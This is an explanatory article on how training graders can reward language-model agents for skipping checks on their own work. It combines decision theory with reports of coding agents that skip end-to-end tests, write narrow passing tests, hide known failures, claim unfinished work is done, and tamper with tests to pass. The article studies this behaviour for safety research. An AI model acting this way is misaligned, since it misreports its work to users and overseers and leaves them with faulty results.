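# Training rewards that discourage AI agents from checking their own work

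## The claim that training discourages checking

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to work through a task. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, until it stops and reports to whoever set the task. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, which scores attempts at practice tasks and adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Before it reports, an agent can test or inspect its own work, which is called self-verification, or checking. It can also make a completion claim, a statement that the task is done, without checking. Some researchers suspect that training can push agents towards doing this. If the score depends on how finished the work appears, running a test could lower the score by revealing a fault and may do little to raise it.

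Ryan Greenblatt reported behaviour of this sort in April 2026, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The post draws mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models that have since had several successors. He found that they strongly tended to avoid running end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole system the way a user would. They tended to write unit tests instead, which each cover one small piece of code, and often narrow ones that were almost sure to pass. When he explicitly asked for end-to-end testing, they still did it badly.

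In one of Greenblatt's examples, he wanted Opus 4.5 to convert a code base to asynchronous execution so that a user could interrupt the program at various points. The model's plan included testing the changes. It wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program still called the old ones. It did not build any of the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests passed only because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

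When asked whether it had completed the full instructions, a model that had just reported success would typically admit at once that it hadn't. Greenblatt counted this partly in the models' favour, since they did not lie when asked directly, and partly against them, since they may have had the information in some form when they wrote the report.

In another case, an agent was setting up new development machines with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines, and when he asked the agent about it, the agent already knew. Unlike an agent that avoids tests, this one had evidence of the failure and left it out of its report, so more checking would not have helped.

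Greenblatt guesses that the tests are missing because, during training, seeing a test fail was correlated with poor reward. The models would then have learned to avoid seeing failures while still appearing to have tested well. He expects the effect to be strongest where a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the work, since such a failure makes sound work look bad and the agent has to spend effort finding out that it was a false alarm. He marked this item in his list "lower confidence", and he thinks poor engineering taste may be part of the cause, as the models may just be bad at judging how to try out a finished system.

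A correlation between failed tests and low reward isn't enough to support the guess that training discourages checking. Any decent grader produces that correlation, because faulty work both fails tests and scores badly. Training gives an agent a reason to avoid testing only if running the test itself lowers the score, compared with submitting the same work untested.

Greenblatt's experience may not be typical. He gives the models very hard tasks, often ones whose results no program can easily check, and he runs many of them in software that lets agents work for long stretches without a person. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to meet these problems much less often. For many of his examples, he could not say how much was misalignment and how much was lack of ability. In the LessWrong comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee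 of an AI lab accepted the description but thought that Greenblatt's way of working brought out the behaviour more reliably than most uses do. Another commenter described similar behaviour in day-to-day coding, writing that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something and then called the newly failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether the test had failed before.

Measured rates of overclaiming vary widely with the task and the definition. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, started from Greenblatt's post and found severe overselling in 1.8% of coding sessions from a public dataset and in 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. Overselling counted as severe only if it was flagrant or consequential, so quietly omitting a test would often not count. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity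 in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents on a benchmark of file reviews and found misleading reports in 80.4% of the runs they had left incomplete.

The models have also changed since April. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which the company says "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back", and one LessWrong commenter who tried it found it better about half-finished work. The problem persists, though it may have taken a different form. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of newer models including Claude Opus 5.5, agents whose work failed still tended to stop early and report success, often after passing tests they had written based on their own misreading of the task.

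### Attempts, rewards and graders

Whether training could produce such behaviour depends on what earns reward. In an attempt, or rollout, the agent works on one task, from the instructions to the final report. The transcript records the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' outputs and the report. A grader then gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The grader can be a program, a person or another language model (called a judge).

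*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes the procedure as letting the model try its own path, checking where it ended up, and pushing it towards the paths that led to correct answers. Nobody has to demonstrate a good attempt. The model makes many attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely and those in lower-scoring attempts less likely.

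In the simplest arrangement, the grader gives an outcome reward, a single score for the result of an attempt, and no reward for the steps along the way. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) says outcome rewards are widely used because they require few resources and are highly reliable, since only the final answer needs verifying. Its leading example is the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *VeriGate* (2026) identifies a drawback, which is that a single score does not directly show which steps were useful. Developers can also score the steps with process rewards, but these usually come from learned models, which have their own biases and which an agent can learn to exploit.

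Under a pure outcome reward, a test that the agent runs partway through a task can change the reward only by changing something the grader later looks at, such as the finished work or the wording of the report.

What the grader looks at therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to evaluating agents rather than training them, gives an example. An agent asked to book a flight may write at the end that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Suppose the booking silently failed and the agent didn't check. Three kinds of grader would treat this attempt differently.

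A program that tests the final state would query the database, find no reservation and give no reward. Training environments that use such tests are common. In *ProCredit* (2026), each task comes with a set of executable checks on facts about the environment. In its worked example, an agent reads a list, changes a time and disables an entry called Gym, but leaves an entry called Work switched on, and its outcome reward is zero. Reading the list earned the agent no credit, but checking again before stopping would have shown it that Work was still on, and switching it off would have earned the full reward.

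A grader who reads an agent's report sees only the agent's answer. Many tasks have no exact test, and for these a developer can prompt a language model to decide, yes or no, whether a response satisfies the instructions. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this approach and notes that a single verdict on a complex request can be noisy. A person rating final answers is in much the same position. Without access to the database, either the model or the person may accept the agent's claim that the flight is booked and give full reward.

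A grader that reads the transcript has more evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a grader for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It scores the quality of the agent's execution from the full action history and screenshots, and separately gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. In the flight example, such a grader might notice that the agent never confirmed the booking. It might also miss this, because the transcript would show the missing reservation only if the agent had queried the database.

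Real training mixes these designs, and none of them is perfect. A program's tests can miss a fault, and for that fault at least, they are like a reader who accepts a false claim.

### The argument

The suspicion that training discourages checking is a special case of an older argument about training. A LessWrong curator's notice recommending *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* summarizes it. Training can select between two strategies only as far as the grader can tell their results apart. On tasks that are hard to check, graders cannot tell work that succeeds from work that only looks successful, so both earn the same reward. Looking successful is usually easier, so the model ends up pursuing that.

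Applied to an agent's checks on its own work, the argument runs as follows.

1. On some training tasks the grader pays for apparent completion. It gives faulty work the same reward as sound work when the fault does not show. (This premise is about graders.)
2. A check can reveal a fault, and an agent that has found a fault may finish with a report or a transcript that scores lower. A check that finds nothing wrong adds no reward, because the grader would have accepted the completion claim anyway. (This premise is about agents, and about what they do with bad news.)
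3. Training strengthens whatever scored higher. (This premise is about learning.)
4. So, on those tasks, training makes checking rarer while completion claims stay as common as before.

Reward-optimal behaviour is the behaviour that scores best on average under a given grader. The term does not imply intention. An agent can learn to skip tests because attempts without them scored higher, even if it never thinks about the grader or plans to deceive anyone. Greenblatt suspects that the behaviour he observed comes from a jumble of learned drives and motivated reasoning. He does not think the models have coherent misaligned goals or sabotage their work on purpose. The lab employee who commented on the post likewise attributed the behaviour to simple heuristics rather than strategy.

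The premises are open to different kinds of doubt. Whether the first is true depends on the task. It is false for a booking task whose grader queries the database, and plausible for a research summary that a judge reads once. Researchers can also make it true by design. The experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reward a model for calling a program correct without running the tests that would show whether it is. Companies publish little about the mix of graders they use in training, so outsiders have to infer how often the premise holds there mostly from the finished models' behaviour.

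The third premise may fail, even though it sounds like a definition of reinforcement learning. An algorithm works from a limited number of noisy attempts, so a small difference in average reward may not affect what the agent learns. Greenblatt also saw the behaviour in his own projects, not in training, so a habit learned under weak graders would have to carry over to work for a user who would much rather hear about the fault.

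Most of the dispute concerns the second premise, which depends on what happens after a check fails. An agent that repairs the fault may gain if the grader would otherwise have caught it. An agent that cannot repair the fault and says so may lose the reward that an untested claim would have earned. If the grader reads only the report, an agent that finds the fault and leaves it out, as in the case of the setup script, does as well as one that never checked. Explaining why an agent would avoid the test altogether therefore requires another factor, such as a grader that reads the transcript, an agent that tends to be honest about what it has found, or a disadvantage to running the test itself. Greenblatt mentions two possible disadvantages when he discusses why agents stop early, a penalty on length and the danger of running out of room before the task is finished.

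The checking argument differs from the general one in the role that effort plays. In the LessWrong version, the two strategies earn equal reward, and the one that takes less effort wins. Under the second premise, which is stronger, a check can lower expected reward even when it takes no time. This is surprising, because someone who only wants to make the right decision, and who can ignore a test's result, cannot expect to do worse by running a test that requires no time or effort.

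## When gathering evidence lowers expected payoff

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", in response to a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. The horse might have one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything known about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, each probability correctly states how far its evidence supports a win, so Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good proved that when evidence is free, someone who looks at it before betting can expect to do at least as well as someone who bets straight away, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

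### Good's theorem

Suppose a person has to choose one of several acts, and the payoff of each act depends on which of several hypotheses is true. The person has a probability for each hypothesis and can make a free observation before choosing. Good's theorem is that the expected payoff of choosing after the observation is at least as high as that of choosing without it, and strictly higher if some possible result would change the choice.

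The proof is short. Let uᵢⱼ be the payoff of act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true, let Eₖ be the k-th possible result, and define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

This is the part of act j's expected payoff that comes from the cases in which the result is Eₖ. Adding up the parts gives the act's whole expected payoff. A person who chooses now must pick one act for all the results together, so choosing now is worth

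maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

A person who looks first can pick a different act for each result. By Bayes's theorem, the best act after seeing Eₖ is the one with the largest f(j, k), so looking first is worth

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).

The second quantity cannot be smaller than the first, because someone who has seen the result can still choose the act they would have chosen without it. For every result, the largest f(j, k) is therefore at least as big as the f(j, k) of that act.

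A person has finished a piece of work and must decide whether to ship it. The work is sound with probability 0.7. The payoff is 1 for shipping sound work, −1 for shipping broken work, and 0 for holding the work back. Without a test, shipping has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is better than holding. With a perfect, free test, the person ships the work if it passes and holds it if it fails, so the expected payoff rises to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The test is worth the difference, 0.3. All of the gain comes from the cases where the work is broken and the test changes the decision from shipping to holding.

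A less accurate test has a lower value, but never a negative one. If the test passes all sound work and catches only half of the faults, its value falls to 0.15. Suppose it also fails 30% of sound work. A failed test is then more likely to be a false alarm (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) than a real fault (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), so the person ships whatever the result and the test has no value. Greenblatt expects agents to avoid tests most when the tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the work. Under Good's theorem, such a test can be useless, but it can lower the payoff only if some other factor is involved, such as the effort of tracing the false alarm.

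Others reached versions of the result before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched one in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

Ramsey's version can be drawn as a graph of the expected payoff of the best available act against the probability p that the work is sound. In the shipping example, the line is flat at 0 up to p = 0.5, because holding is best in that range, and then climbs to 1 at p = 1. A perfect test moves p from 0.7 to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 with probability 0.3, so p stays the same on average. But because the line bends upwards, the average payoff with the test is 0.7, compared with 0.4 without it. The line bends, and information has value here, because the person can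 switch from one act to another.

### What the proof takes for granted

Good's theorem assumes that making the observation does not itself reduce the payoff. In the example, a perfect test is not worth running if running it subtracts more than 0.3 from the payoff. The philosopher Wheeler reports a piece of Bayesian lore that every supposed exception to the theorem involves a hidden loss of this kind. Once that loss is counted, the person faces an ordinary trade-off between the quality of a choice and what they give up to make it.

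Some observations also change the thing observed. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but lights it beforehand to make sure it is dry. If testing the work destroyed it, the person would have nothing to ship and would get 0 instead of 0.4.

Good's proof also assumes that the person will update by conditioning, which means replacing the probability of each claim with its probability given what they have learned, and will then choose the act with the highest expected payoff. They must also be certain in advance that they will do both. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make them believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst act.

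Less exotic doubts can also lower the expected payoff of gathering evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people have good reasons to be unsure how they will update, and that this uncertainty can make it rational to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose the person in the shipping example has a chance r of reading the result backwards and acting on the mistake. The expected payoff of testing is then 0.7(1 − r) − 0.3r, which is 0.7 − r. If r is above 0.3, they do better to ship without testing.

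A person can also read the result correctly and still act against their earlier wishes. Economists call preferences time-inconsistent if a person's plans and later choices conflict even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies someone with such preferences who decides whether to consume a good that may harm them later. The person can sample information about the harm for free, but cannot commit to future behaviour. Carrillo and Mariotti found that the person may stop sampling before they know how harmful the good is.

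Suppose a pleasure is worth 1 and its later harm is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3. Someone planning ahead would prefer to abstain in both cases. But at the moment of temptation, the same person counts later harm at half its size. If they don't know which harm to expect, they count the average of 2.25 as 1.125 and abstain. If they learn that the harm is 1.5, they count it as 0.75 and give in. From the planner's point of view, free information has created a 50% chance of losing 0.5. Carrillo and Mariotti show that in their model, every equilibrium with this kind of ignorance is better than full learning for all of the person's successive selves.

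People do turn down this kind of information, though not always to stay disciplined. In *Strategic self-ignorance*, an experiment with restaurant-style meals, 58% of subjects chose to ignore free calorie information, and the subjects at risk ate significantly more as a result. The study's model explains this choice by guilt, since not knowing the calories gives people an excuse to indulge. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, ignorance instead helps people abstain.

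### Payoffs that depend on having looked

The assumption that matters most for agents is that an act has the same payoff whether or not the person has looked, as long as the facts are the same. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. They prefer the novel for its suspense, but if they read a plot summary that revealed the villain, they would prefer the biography. They are right to refuse the summary, because reading it would make the novel a worse choice.

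One reader of Schwarz's post objected that reading a novel with a known villain is a different act. The case would then not be a counterexample to the theorem, but only because the theorem would no longer apply to it, since the person who looks and the person who does not would have different options.

In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. If you choose without further evidence, you can expect to get the dollar. Someone offers you a note naming the box with the money, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff drops to $0.90. The psychologist arranged the payoffs to suit an uninformed choice, so even fairly good information can only lead you away from the box with the money.

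The theorem also depends on how a person evaluates acts. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take just an opaque box or take both it and a visible $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if a reliable predictor expected the person to take it alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking the opaque box alone. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside the opaque box and assumes that the predictor is just as reliable for people who get the offer. Someone who looks will take both boxes whatever they see, so looking is a sign that the box is empty, and an evidential decision theorist refuses. Looking doesn't cause the box to be empty, so a theory that ranks acts by their effects gives no such reason to refuse.

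### Preferences other than expected utility

Good assumed that the chooser maximises expected utility. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that people will sometimes refuse free information if their preferences violate independence, a central condition of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.

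Some people violate independence in a pair of choices adapted from a problem by the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is just the first pair with an 89% chance of nothing mixed into both options. If such a person could find out for free, before choosing from the second pair, whether they are in the 11% of cases where they can win, they would decline. They know that if they learned they were, they would take the certain million. Looking therefore amounts to accepting an 11% chance of $1 million, which they like less than the 10% chance of $5 million they would pick without looking.

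Wakker treats this as an argument for independence, since he thinks a rational agent should always welcome free information. He admits his argument can seem circular, because a defender of independence can answer any apparent violation by saying the information changed something else about the situation.

In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, by contrast, refusing free evidence can be a sensible way to pursue one's goals. Her theory allows for attitudes to risk that expected utility leaves out. Briggs (2015), reviewing *Risk and Rationality*, explains that Buchak offers the theory as an account of ideal rationality, not as a description of how people choose. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if her kind of risk-avoidance is rational, then avoiding evidence can even be commendable from the standpoint of having accurate beliefs.

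*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem can also fail for people who lack a single precise probability for each hypothesis. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld reached a similar conclusion for people who hold a range of probabilities and judge each act by its worst expected payoff over that range. They also found an exception when probabilities add up properly over finitely many possibilities but not over infinitely many. Good's proof requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold after looking, which may not be true in this case.

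These exceptions do little to explain why an agent skips tests. Reinforcement learning raises average reward, which is a form of expected payoff, and the rewards are ordinary numbers. If a test lowers an agent's reward, the more likely reasons are that the test uses time or other resources, that the agent responds badly to the result, or that someone else responds to it.

### When someone else sees the result

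Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that the value of a piece of news can depend heavily on who else learns it. In his example, everyone owns the same amount of corn, which is 100 units now and either 200 units (probability 0.6) or 80 units (probability 0.4) next year. People can trade claims to next year's corn but cannot produce more of it. With no news about next year, each person's expected utility is 9.537.

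If one person secretly learns what next year will be like, they can sell their claims on the outcome that will not happen to people who still think it might. Their expected utility rises from 9.537 to 10.210, or to 10.883 if they also speculate on the price change that follows when the news gets out. If everyone learns the news at once, prices adjust immediately, so nobody can gain by trading and expected utility stays at 9.537. Any money the community spent on the forecast would be wasted. Public information does have value when people can use it to decide what to produce.

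Public news can also do harm if it arrives before people have insured each other. Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will flood, with equal chances for each. The dry field will yield 200 units and the flooded one 80. If they agree in advance to share, each is sure of 140. If a forecast reveals which field will flood before they agree, the farmer with the dry field has no reason to share. The total harvest is the same, but with the utility function from Hirshleifer's example, an even chance of 200 or 80 units is worth only as much as a guaranteed 126. Both farmers would have paid to stop the forecast. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

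Neither farmer can undo the harm by ignoring the forecast, because the other farmer has seen it too. Wheeler cites the economist Martin Osborne's general point that a person deciding alone can always disregard what they have learned, but a player in a game may end up worse off when the others know that player is better informed.

The same thing can happen to a worker who delivers work to a client. Suppose again that the work is sound with probability 0.7, that a perfect test is free, and that the worker cannot repair a fault. The client sees the result of any test and pays 1, or nothing if the test finds a fault. A worker who skips the test gets 1 for certain. A worker who runs it gets 1 only if the work passes, for an expected payment of 0.7. The test is therefore worth 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 to the worker.

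The test was worth +0.3 to the person who shipped their own work, but it is worth −0.3 to the worker. The difference again comes entirely from the 30% of cases in which the work is faulty, where the test saves the first person from a loss of 1 but loses the worker a payment of 1. This breaks the assumption that the payoff does not depend on whether anyone has looked, since the worker now receives 1 for delivering faulty work if nobody has tested it and 0 if the worker has. If the worker could test in private and say nothing, they could deliver the faulty work anyway and collect the full payment, so the test would be worth zero.

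Suppose the client pays an amount equal to the probability that the work is sound, given everything they have seen. Untested work with a 0.7 probability of being sound earns 0.7. After a perfect test, the same work earns 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, which also averages 0.7, so testing doesn't change the worker's expected pay. The same is true of an imperfect test, as long as the client interprets its results correctly, because each result moves the client's probability up or down but the average stays at 0.7.

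If the client pays 1 for work that passed, nothing for work that failed and q for untested work, a perfect test is worth 0.7 − q to the worker.

| Payment for untested work (q) | Expected pay without a test | Expected pay with a test | Value of the test to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as for work that passed | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.7, the probability that it is sound | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
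| 0.4, what it is worth to the client | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.7 | +0.7 |

The third row assumes that the client gains 1 from sound work and loses 1 from broken work, like the person in the first example. A client who pays 0.4 for untested work passes all of Good's gain on to the worker. The worker's loss arises because the first client treats the absence of a test as a success and so pays too much for untested work.

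Skipping the test costs the client more than it saves the worker. If the worker skips it, the first client pays 1 for work worth 0.4 on average and so loses 0.6 on average. If the worker runs it, the client pays 1 for sound work, pays nothing for broken work, which they do not use, and breaks even. The test would therefore leave the client 0.6 better off and the worker 0.3 worse off, a combined gain of 0.3. This equals the value of the test to someone shipping their own work.

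A client who knew that testing was free might wonder why the worker had no result to show, and a rule requiring disclosure could make use of that suspicion. In training, the grader takes the client's place, and whether a check raises the agent's expected reward also depends on how often the agent can repair the faults it finds and how often the grader would have found them itself. Even if the grader judged untested work perfectly and gave a reward equal to the probability that the work was sound, an agent that could not repair faults would have no reason to test. If running the test reduced its reward even slightly, the agent would do better not to test.

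## How the grader decides whether a check pays

The worker in the last example could not repair faults, and the client paid in full for work whose faults nobody had exposed. But an agent in training can often fix the faults it finds, and many graders catch some faults themselves. The simple model below, built for this reference, includes both possibilities. It gives the value of a check, which is the agent's expected reward with the check minus its expected reward without it.

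### The formula

An agent has finished a piece of work, and the work is sound with probability q. (In the last table q was a payment, but from here on it is this probability.) Sound work earns a reward of 1. If the work is faulty and the agent has not found the fault, the grader pays 1 anyway with probability m, the miss rate, and otherwise pays nothing. An agent that submits its work unchecked can therefore expect

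q + (1 − q)m.

A check costs c, which stands for whatever running it takes off the reward regardless of the result. If there is a fault, the check finds it with probability d. The agent then repairs the fault with probability ρ, the repair rate, and earns 1. If it cannot repair the fault, its expected reward is x. An agent that checks can expect

q + (1 − q)[d(ρ + (1 − ρ)x) + (1 − d)m] − c.

The value of the check is the difference between the two:

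(1 − q)d[ρ + (1 − ρ)x − m] − c.

A check changes the agent's expected reward only if it finds a fault. Sound work earns 1 with or without the check, and missing a fault leaves the expected reward at m. The expected effect of checking is therefore the chance of finding a fault, (1 − q)d, multiplied by the change in expected reward from m to ρ + (1 − ρ)x when the agent finds one.

The worker who could not repair faults is a special case, with q = 0.7, d = 1, ρ = 0, m = 1, x = 0 and no cost. The formula gives 0.3 × (0 − 1) = −0.3, as before.

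The repair rate depends partly on how much the check reveals. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents that were told only that verification had failed repaired a third to a half of their misses in one round. The paper concludes that giving an agent more attempts is an inefficient substitute for telling it what is wrong. The value of x depends on the agent as well as the grader, since an agent that cannot fix a fault may admit it, leave it out of the report or disguise it.

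*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for an agent that bears the consequences of its own choice. The agent can act on a stored memory, verify it first, or abstain. Suppose the memory is false with probability 0.2 and the verifier is right 90% of the time. Verifying can then help only if the loss from acting on a false memory is between about 1.4 and 37 times the loss from abstaining. The agent would act below that range and abstain above it whatever the verifier returned, so verifying would waste resources but do no other harm. The calculation has no equivalent of x, because nobody else reacts to the result.

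### When a check pays

If a check is free, the agent gains from it when ρ + (1 − ρ)x is greater than m and loses when it is less. q and d affect only the size of the gain or loss.

If m = 1, the bracket equals −(1 − ρ)(1 − x), which is never positive when x ≤ 1. The grader gives full credit for every undiscovered fault, so a repair adds nothing and no check is worthwhile. Even with no cost, a check leaves an agent that repairs everything no better or worse off. If m = 0, the bracket cannot be negative, and a check is worthwhile whenever its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

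If x = m, the bracket is ρ(1 − m), so a check loses at most its cost, consistent with Good's theorem. The equality can hold because the agent hides a bad result from a grader that reads only the report. It also holds when a grader tests the finished work and ignores everything the agent says about it.

A free check has negative value only if x falls below m by more than ρ(1 − m)/(1 − ρ). For an agent that repairs half of the faults it finds, this threshold is 0.4 when the miss rate is 0.6, but 0.1 when the miss rate is 0.9. When the miss rate is high, repairing a fault adds little reward, so even a small penalty for a discovered fault can outweigh the gain. If an unrepaired discovery earns no reward (x = 0), a free check has positive value only if the repair rate exceeds the miss rate.

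The value of x can also be larger than m. An agent might use what it has learned about a fault to disguise it better, in which case checking raises the agent's reward for a bad reason. A developer can also reward admissions directly. *TIAR* (2026) discusses a scheme for question answering that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, so a model should decline when its chance of being right is below one half. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scheme gives 0.5 for declining. If an agent's grader worked this way and never missed a fault, a free check would benefit even an agent that could not repair anything, because admitting a fault would earn 0.5 instead of 0.

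*TIAR* replaces the fixed reward for declining to answer, which ignores how difficult the question is, with one that depends on how often the model's sampled attempts at the question succeed. The reward is 1 if all the attempts fail and −1 if they all succeed.

A grader can also reward or penalize the check itself. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge of agents that operate graphical interfaces, and the judge can probe the interface before giving its verdict. A correct verdict gets a larger reward if the judge did not probe, and a wrong verdict gets a larger penalty if it did not probe. This is meant to teach the judge to stop once it has enough evidence. Here, c is positive when the verdict is right and negative when it is wrong.

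### Three graders

Suppose half of an agent's work is sound (q = 0.5), and a check finds 60% of faults (d = 0.6) and carries a penalty of 0.03. The agent repairs half of the faults it finds (ρ = 0.5). These detection and repair rates are close to the averages of 61% and 49% that Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured across ten agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* The values of m and x are assumptions chosen to show how much the grader matters.

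| What the grader does | m | x | Expected reward without the check | Expected reward with the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the final state | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.655 | +0.105 |
| Reads the report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.935 | −0.015 |
| Reads the transcript | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.83 | −0.12 |

In every row, the check raises the share of sound work from 50% to 65%, so a user who wants sound work would want the agent to run it each time. Only the grader that tests the final state rewards the agent for running it.

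The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how the team builds rewards for coding agents, explains that test-based rewards usually depend only on the final state of the code. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an agent on 1,700 tasks with graders of this kind. The agent had no reference solution and could not see the tests for the behaviour it had to add, so it had to produce any evidence that its work was correct itself.

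With the numbers above, if the grader tests the final state, a check is worthwhile until the miss rate m reaches 0.8. Even tests with obvious gaps can therefore encourage checking. But the miss rate can rise during training, because agents may learn to exploit the tests. In the Qwen Team's experiments, agents passed tests by retrieving the original fix or tampering with the tests. Across three benchmarks, the agent resolved 28.57% of tasks through such shortcuts and 40.22% legitimately. After the team added a judge of task quality and monitored the agent's behaviour, shortcuts fell to 0.56% of tasks and legitimate solutions rose to 60.53%.

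With the grader that reads the report, the check has a negative value only because of the deduction for running it. Without that deduction, it would be worth +0.015. This assumes that the agent does not admit faults it cannot repair. If it admits them and the grader gives 0.2 for an admission, the check is worth −0.12, the same as with the grader that reads the transcript. A grader that reads reports can therefore strongly discourage an honest agent from checking while barely discouraging one that conceals its failures.

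The grader that reads the transcript sees the failed test whether or not the agent mentions it. As in the flight example, it may still miss a fault that nobody has exposed, so the table gives it the same miss rate as the grader that reads only the report. Measurements of real judges are needed to establish how realistic that combination is. Under these assumptions, an agent would have to repair every fault it found just to break even on checking. If the check found 90% of faults instead of 60%, its value would fall from −0.12 to −0.165. With the grader that tests the final state, the same improvement would raise the check's value from +0.105 to about +0.17.

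A developer could change this by having the grader look for faults itself. If x stayed at 0.2, the check would neither raise nor lower the agent's average reward when the grader caught half of the undiscovered faults. For web pages, the Qwen Team uses a judge that operates the finished page in a live browser instead of inspecting its source code. The team found that length alone was less likely to mislead this judge than judges that only read the code.

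### False alarms and visible repairs

So far, a check on sound work has cost only c. In practice, a test may fail even though the work is sound. Let a be the probability of a false alarm on sound work, and let ℓ be the average reward lost as a result. The value of a check becomes

(1 − q)d[ρ + (1 − ρ)x − m] − qaℓ − c.

The loss can arise because the agent spends effort tracing the alarm, reports a failure that does not exist, or breaks the work while trying to fix it. A judge that reads the transcript may also lower the agent's score for the failed test. If 10% of sound work sets off a false alarm and the average loss per alarm is 0.4, the new term reduces the value of a check in the example by 0.02. Only a much larger reduction would discourage checking under the grader that tests the final state. Greenblatt suspects that false alarms deter agents from testing, but in this model they have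 a large effect on their own only if they are frequent and each causes a large loss.

False alarms matter more as agents improve. If 90% of the work is sound, the benefit of a check under the grader that tests the final state falls from 0.135 to 0.027. With the same figures, the loss from false alarms rises from 0.02 to 0.036. The check would then lower expected reward even if it had no other drawbacks. Good's theorem does not protect an agent if either the agent or its grader treats every reported failure as real.

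Trying to repair correct work can break it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly verify and repair a plan when both steps are unreliable. In some of the measured trajectories, repairing a valid plan made it invalid about 94% of the time.

A fault may also cost reward after the agent has repaired it, because the grader saw that it was there. Suppose repaired work pays 1 − s instead of 1. The bracket becomes

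ρ(1 − s) + (1 − ρ)x − m.

If s = 0.2, the value of the check under the grader that reads the transcript falls from −0.12 to −0.15. In the original model, a free check never hurts the best agents, which repair every fault. In this variant, it hurts them whenever s is larger than 1 − m. With a miss rate of 0.9, a deduction of more than 0.1 for a visible but repaired fault is enough to make the check harmful. A grader that looks only at the final state cannot make this deduction because it never sees the repair.

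Some methods for scoring steps of mathematical reasoning have a similar effect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels each partial solution, from the first step up to a given point, by whether it contains an error. Once one step is wrong, every longer partial solution counts as wrong, even if a later step corrects the mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) criticises earlier labelling methods for stopping at the first error and overlooking useful corrections. It counts a step as correct if it fixes an earlier mistake or starts a new approach without errors.

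Under labels of the first kind, the agent gets no reward for correcting a mistake. If the grader would have detected the mistake anyway, the agent loses the same reward whether or not it checks. Checking lowers the reward only if it exposes a mistake the grader would otherwise have missed.

### Environments with no way to report failure

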